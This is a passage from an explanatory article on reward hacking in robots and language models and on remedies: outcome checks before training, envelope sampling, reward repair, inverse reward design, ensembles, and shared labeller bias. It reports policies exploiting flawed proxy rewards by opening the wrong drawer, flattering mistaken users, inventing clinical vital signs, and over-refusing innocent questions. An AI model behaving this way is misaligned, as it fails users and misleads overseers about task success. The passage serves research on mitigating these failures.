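| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

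Robometer looked accurate overall because most failures were easy to recognize. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. For wrong-drawer failures, which made up 17% of all failures, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance. For the other failures, it was about 91%.

Both outcomes became more common for the reason given earlier for flattery. At the start of optimization, an outcome spreads if its average proxy reward is higher than the average for all attempts. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Both outcomes therefore grew at the expense of failures in which the robot achieved little. Wrong-drawer failures spread even though Robometer scored them slightly lower than successes.

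This suggests a check that a designer can run before training. The designer runs the initial policy, sorts its attempts by outcome, scores them with the proxy, and looks for a bad outcome that scores higher on average than the attempts it could replace. Luo and colleagues needed between 120 and 512 attempts for the check, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube on a block next to a similar decoy. The check predicted that training would make the robot stack the decoy more often in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training on Robometer raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and lowered it to zero in the other two.

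The researchers also found a repair that needs no labels. After each attempt, they used the simulator to return every object that the instruction didn't name to its original place, then had Robometer score images of the result. A robot that had opened only the upper drawer therefore appeared to have done nothing. Training on these scores raised successes by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points. On a physical robot, policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, and policies trained with the repair did so in 10.8%.

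The check takes little effort, but it finds only failures that the initial policy already produces and the designer can recognize. A one-in-a-thousand failure has only a 40% chance of appearing in 512 attempts. The designer also has to know to count "opened the wrong drawer" as a category, although watching the highest-scoring failures would probably reveal it. Finding rarer errors requires a better way to choose which outputs to examine.

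### Labels where optimization will go

The standard remedy is to repeatedly label the latest policy's outputs and retrain. The labels then cover outputs the policy actually produces, but every round requires new labels and another training run. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling, which tries to anticipate, before the final training run, where optimization could lead.

One method starts with the policy that results from optimizing the current proxy reward, then considers every reward function within a chosen distance of that proxy. For each output x, E(x) is the highest probability that x would have after optimization against any of these reward functions. The method picks outputs for labelling in proportion to E(x).

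Sampling in proportion to E minimizes the worst-case coverage factor in the bound on regret. For any sampling distribution ρ, this factor C is the largest value of E(x)/ρ(x), so E(x) is at most C × ρ(x) for every output x. Because the probabilities ρ(x) sum to 1, adding this inequality up over all outputs shows that C is at least the sum of E. Sampling in proportion to E makes C equal to that sum.

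In the simplest case, E(x) depends only on the output's probability s under the proxy-optimized policy:

E(x) = s / (s + (1 − s) × e^(−βS))

Here S is the largest difference the designer allows between the proxy's errors on any two outputs. If βS is 3, an output with s = 0.5 gets a value of 0.95 and one with s = 0.01 gets 0.17. The second output is 50 times as rare as the first under the optimized policy but only about 6 times as rare in the sample. The designer therefore labels outputs that the current proxy favours and rarer ones that a slightly different reward would favour. To build this sample, the designer can draw outputs from the optimized policy and discard the common ones more often than the rare ones.

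Sampling from the envelope can require far fewer labels than sampling from the base policy. Suppose K different bad outputs equally share a total probability of ε under the base policy, and each label corrects only its own output. Finding a particular bad output then takes K/ε samples from the base policy on average, and finding all K multiplies this by a logarithmic factor. With K = 100 and ε = 0.001, about 760,000 labels would be enough to find them all with 95% confidence. When optimization is strong enough to expose the errors, the envelope gives every bad output a similar, substantial probability, and about 1,500 labels are enough. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that no other sampling distribution can do much better in this model.

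Their trivia experiment, in which the proxy rewarded agreement with a mistaken user, fits the prediction. At β = 4, correcting the proxy with 256 labels on ordinary samples lowered the rate of wrong answers only from 37.7% to about 33%, while the same number on envelope samples lowered it to 2.1%. Finding both possible answers to all 58 questions took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base policy. With stronger optimization (β = 8), 64 labels were too few, and even envelope samples left 47% of answers wrong.

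In the clinical experiment, revising the scorer with eight labelled notes from the envelope produced scoring rules that gave a zero for any invented set of numerical vital signs. After 128 updates, 1.0% of notes contained three or more such inventions, compared with 19.8% when the scorer was revised with ordinary notes. The reference score for quality was 0.658, slightly above the untrained model's 0.651.

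Labelling the optimized policy's own outputs, as in one round of the standard remedy, worked at least as well here. These results are for 64 updates:

| Source of the eight labelled notes | Severe inventions in 192 notes | Unsupported claims per note | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 29 | 6.72 | 0.589 |
| Proxy-optimized policy | 1 | 3.56 | 0.680 |
| Envelope | 4 | 4.62 | 0.666 |

The envelope has a clearer advantage when a proxy overrates several outputs by different amounts. In a simulation with four such outputs, the optimized policy concentrated on the most overrated one. Labelling that policy's outputs corrected this error but not the other three, so regret stayed above 3.4. With 64 envelope labels, regret fell below 0.2. Repeated rounds of ordinary relabelling would presumably find the remaining errors one at a time, but each would require another training run.

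The guarantee depends on the true reward being within the chosen distance of the proxy. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that this "typically cannot be verified". If the designer chooses too small a distance, the envelope may give too little weight to the outputs that matter most. The envelope also never selects an output that the base policy can't produce, so envelope sampling on the Lavaland training map would reveal nothing about lava.

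### Repairing a reward that someone wrote by hand

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues apply a similar idea to written rewards. Their method keeps the designer's formula and trains a neural network to add a correction that fits people's choices. It relies on comparisons between the optimized policy and a reference policy.

The comparisons alone don't determine which score to change. The cleaning robot's proxy gives 8 points for hiding the mess and 5 for sweeping and mopping. If a person prefers sweeping and mopping, the method could raise the 5 above 8 or lower the 8 below 5. Raising the 5 would leave hiding the mess well ahead of plain sweeping, which scores 3, so a robot whose mop broke would hide the mess again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore penalize changes to the preferred trajectory's score, which makes the method tend to lower the other one. They also penalize corrections where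 the original proxy already ranked the pair correctly. Both penalties fade over successive rounds, in case the original reward was wrong in some other way.

The researchers tested the method on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments. In all four, it matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from scratch, and it usually needed fewer comparisons. It worked even with a random reference policy. But the researchers simulated all the human choices from the true reward, so the labels contained random noise but no systematic mistakes.

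The repaired rewards could also still fail under further optimization. When the researchers trained policies on them for longer than during the repair, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the glucose task. Comparisons had corrected the errors that earlier policies exploited, but the longer training probably led policies to exploit new ones.

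### Treating the written reward as evidence

Another approach accepts that some errors will remain and changes how the agent uses its reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call theirs inverse reward design. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the training environment, which makes it less likely to trust the reward about things that environment didn't contain. The method has four steps:

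1. The agent works out how it would behave in the training environment if it optimized the written reward.
2. It assumes that the designer probably chose a reward that leads to good behaviour there. The better that behaviour is according to some candidate for the true reward, the more likely a designer with that true reward would have been to write this proxy.
3. It uses Bayes' rule to turn this assumption into a probability for each candidate.
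4. It samples candidates from the resulting distribution and picks the plan whose worst score among them is highest.

For a candidate with weights w, the third step gives

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × e^(c × R(w)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the candidate's probability before the agent sees the written reward, R(w) is the score that the candidate gives to the behaviour from the first step, and c measures how reliable the designer is. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Dividing by it keeps a candidate from seeming likely just because it gives high scores to all behaviour.

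In Lavaland, no behaviour on the training map touches lava, so neither R(w) nor Z(w) depends on the lava weight. The agent therefore can't learn anything about lava from the written reward, even if the designer wrote a weight of 0. Suppose the agent considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. On the test map from the earlier example, the dirt path earns 5.7 points under all three, while the lava shortcut earns −12.7, 7.3 or 27.3. The shortcut's worst score is far lower, so the agent takes the dirt path.

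The fourth step is essential. The shortcut's average score is 7.3, so an agent that maximized expected reward would still drive through the lava. Averaging over candidates is the same as using a single reward with average weights, which discards the uncertainty the agent inferred.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to all of a candidate reward function's scores doesn't change which plan scores highest, but it can change which candidate looks worst. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average behaviour on the training map worked best. They suspect the right choice depends on the situation.

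In their experiments, robots that used inverse reward design entered lava much less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. They also avoided cells where two sensors that had previously matched disagreed. The method still helped in the harder versions, which had no feature for lava, but it did worse in the version that used a classifier. The classifier could hide the difference that should have made the robot cautious.

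The main weakness is that the agent also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. If the new terrain were gold worth +10 per step, the shortcut would earn 27.3 points, and the robot would still take the dirt path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the agent should ask the designer in such cases. This seems sensible for a robot that meets one new terrain, but an agent that often meets new situations might have to ask constantly or do very little.

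The method also requires some candidate to be close to the true reward. If the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward could express what the designer wants. The method also assumes that designers make random mistakes, but real designers may all forget the same thing.

More training environments would provide more evidence. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each environment and then inferred a common one. In user studies with a gridworld and a robot arm, this took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments, and led to 69.8% less regret in new ones. It worked best when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. But the value of a feature missing from every environment would remain as uncertain as before.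 Ratner and colleagues planned with the average of the possible rewards, which would not make the robot cautious about such a feature.

### Ensembles and pessimism

Inverse reward design requires solving many planning problems, which is impractical for large systems. An ensemble, a set of reward models that differ in their starting points or training data, represents uncertainty with less computation. A pessimistic agent then optimizes the lowest of the models' scores, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement.

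Optimizing the lowest score from several reward models works when the models make different errors. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trained language models to balance helpfulness and harmlessness. When harmlessness had a high weight, the language models refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, but a second reward model penalized them. An agent that optimized the lower of the two scores would have had much less reason to refuse.

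Taking the lowest score doesn't remove errors that all the models share. Suppose each of five reward models overrates 10% of the base policy's outputs by 1 point, and all other outputs score the same. If the errors are independent, all five overrate only 1 output in 100,000. Those outputs become the majority only when β passes 11.5, compared with 2.2 for a single model. But if half of each model's errors are common to all five, the lowest score is still too high on 5% of outputs, and the threshold rises only to 2.9, no matter how many more models with the same shared errors are added.

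Robometer and RoboReward-8B share an error of this kind. Their scores average 0.78 for wrong-drawer failures and about 0.56 for all attempts, so by the rule of Luo and colleagues, training on the average would still make those failures more common. Both models also give these failures high scores, so a penalty for disagreement between the models might do little to lower the reward for them.

Eisenstein and colleagues similarly found that, for language models, ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking, especially when the reward models were pretrained separately. Ensembles did not eliminate it, because in some cases every reward model made the same error. Pessimism has the same drawback as in Lavaland, since it lowers the scores of good answers that are unlike the reward models' training data.

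### When the labellers share the error

Reward models can share an error because the people who labelled their data share it. Sharma and colleagues found, for example, that people tend to prefer answers that match a user's views. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who cite this finding, also propose a less familiar source of bias, the labeller's state while working. If tiring or distressing work makes labellers favour certain answers, such as strongly reassuring ones, the reward model will learn that preference. They have no direct evidence for this hypothesis yet, but their argument about what would happen to such a bias applies to any mistake that labellers share.

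Collecting more labels tends to cancel out independent mistakes but doesn't remove a shared bias. For example, suppose attentive labellers prefer an accurate answer to a flattering one 60% of the time, and tired labellers only 30%. If half the labels come from tired people, the accurate answer wins 45% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the flattering answer a reward 0.2 points higher. A million more labels collected the same way would only make that estimate more precise. Optimizing this reward at β = 10 would multiply the odds of the flattering answer by 7.4.

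None of the methods above would detect this bias if they used the same kind of labels. The reward model would do well on held-out comparisons, because those contain the bias too. Envelope sampling would find the flattering answers, and the labellers would approve them. Reward repair would learn the bias as a correction, and every model in an ensemble would share it. Luo and colleagues avoided the problem because the simulator recorded which drawer had opened, but no comparable record exists for most of what people ask of a chatbot.

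Companies often check label quality by measuring how much labellers agree. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, this doesn't remove a shared bias, since people who make the same mistake also agree. Detecting it would require comparing labels made under different conditions, or by people unlikely to share the bias. Records of the labellers' workload and what they had recently read would help, but researchers outside the companies usually don't have them.
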